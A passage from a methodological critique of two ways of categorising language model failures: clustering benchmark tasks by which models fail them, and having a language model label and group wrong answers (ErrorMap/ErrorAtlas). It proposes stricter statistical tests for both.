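Grouping tasks by their wording mostly separates them by subject, while grouping them by which models fail them can put a science question with a maths problem. Saban prefers a weight of 0.1, which leaves few tasks out, and concludes that which models fail a task is a better guide to kinds of failure than the task's wording.

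However, clusters based on failures may reflect only difficulty. Suppose model A is better than B, and B is better than C. Some tasks defeat only C, harder ones defeat B and C, and the hardest defeat all three. Clustering the tasks by which models fail them gives three groups that differ only in difficulty. To show different kinds of failure, we also need tasks that A fails and B passes.

Saban's permutation test can't settle this. It kept the cluster labels fixed, shuffled each model's passes and failures across the tasks, and recomputed the silhouette score. The real data scored 0.140 in this run, the shuffled data averaged −0.085, and none of the 1,000 shuffles scored as high as the real data. But the comparison is circular, because the clustering method chose the labels to fit the real data. A valid test would run the clustering on each shuffled data set before scoring it.

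The shuffle also removes differences in difficulty, because it preserves how many tasks each model passes but not how many models pass each task. A better null model would preserve both totals. In the example with A, B and C, only one table of passes and failures has those totals, so the test would correctly find nothing beyond difficulty.

Missing data may also make some tasks look more alike than they are. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, so all tasks from those three benchmarks have the same twelve filled-in numbers.

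A better test is to predict the failures of a model that wasn't used in the clustering. Saban predicted which clusters each held-out model would fail on. On the score used, guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A majority vote of the other models, which reflects how hard each cluster is, scored 0.74, while copying the most similar model scored 0.88. The improvement could come from different kinds of failure, but it could also come from matching weak models with other weak models. To tell these apart, we would need to compare the result with a prediction based only on the model's overall ability and the cluster's difficulty.

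The same method gave much cleaner clusters on 363 multi-turn conversation tasks, with a silhouette score of 0.92. But five models can produce only 32 patterns of passes and failures, so many tasks were bound to have identical results. The largest cluster contained 162 tasks that every model failed, and they may have little else in common.

### Categories written by a language model

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied the wrong answers themselves. A language model wrote a short label for the first major error in each of about 7,000 wrong answers, from 83 models and 35 data sets. It then merged the labels into 17 categories, such as "logical reasoning error", "missing required element" and "computation error".

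Labelling errors by type can reveal things that pass-or-fail results don't. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors, including miscalculations and omissions, had little to do with reasoning. This figure depends partly on the choice to label only the first major error in each answer. If a model misreads a question and then makes a faulty deduction, only the misreading counts.

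The checks on the taxonomy are weaker. It covered 95.2% of the errors, but a taxonomy with the single category "mistake" would cover all of them. In another check, a second language model was given an error with its assigned category and a random alternative. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, but a random alternative is often easy to reject. For example, it is easy to tell that a missing paragraph is not a unit conversion error, but harder to choose between "incomplete reasoning" and "logical reasoning error".

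Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared their results with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and found similar proportions. The largest categories in the manual analysis were reasoning errors (39%) and lack of specific knowledge (35%). But similar proportions don't show that two labellers agree on individual errors, since each could put 39% under "reasoning" without choosing any of the same ones. When Saban had a second language model relabel an earlier set of failure clusters, it disagreed with the first mostly about whether the failures were due to reasoning or lack of knowledge.

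### More than the labeller's vocabulary

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the process with different prompts, samples and a smaller model, and judged by hand that the main categories were similar. A stricter test would be to have two labellers separately create categories for the same set of wrong answers, then compare their groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which ignores category names. It would help if one labeller were a person, because language models trained on similar text may describe errors in similar ways.

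Labellers could agree perfectly just because they share a vocabulary, so the categories should also predict something the labellers didn't see. If computation errors are a distinct kind of failure, giving models a calculator should fix many of them but few logical reasoning errors. If models have distinct weaknesses, a model's rate of computation errors on some benchmarks should help predict its rate on others, even after we account for its overall accuracy.

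Researchers could also combine the two approaches. Among equally difficult tasks, the same models should tend to fail those that produce the same category of error. Saban's lists of passes and failures contain no words, so a labeller's vocabulary couldn't produce this result.
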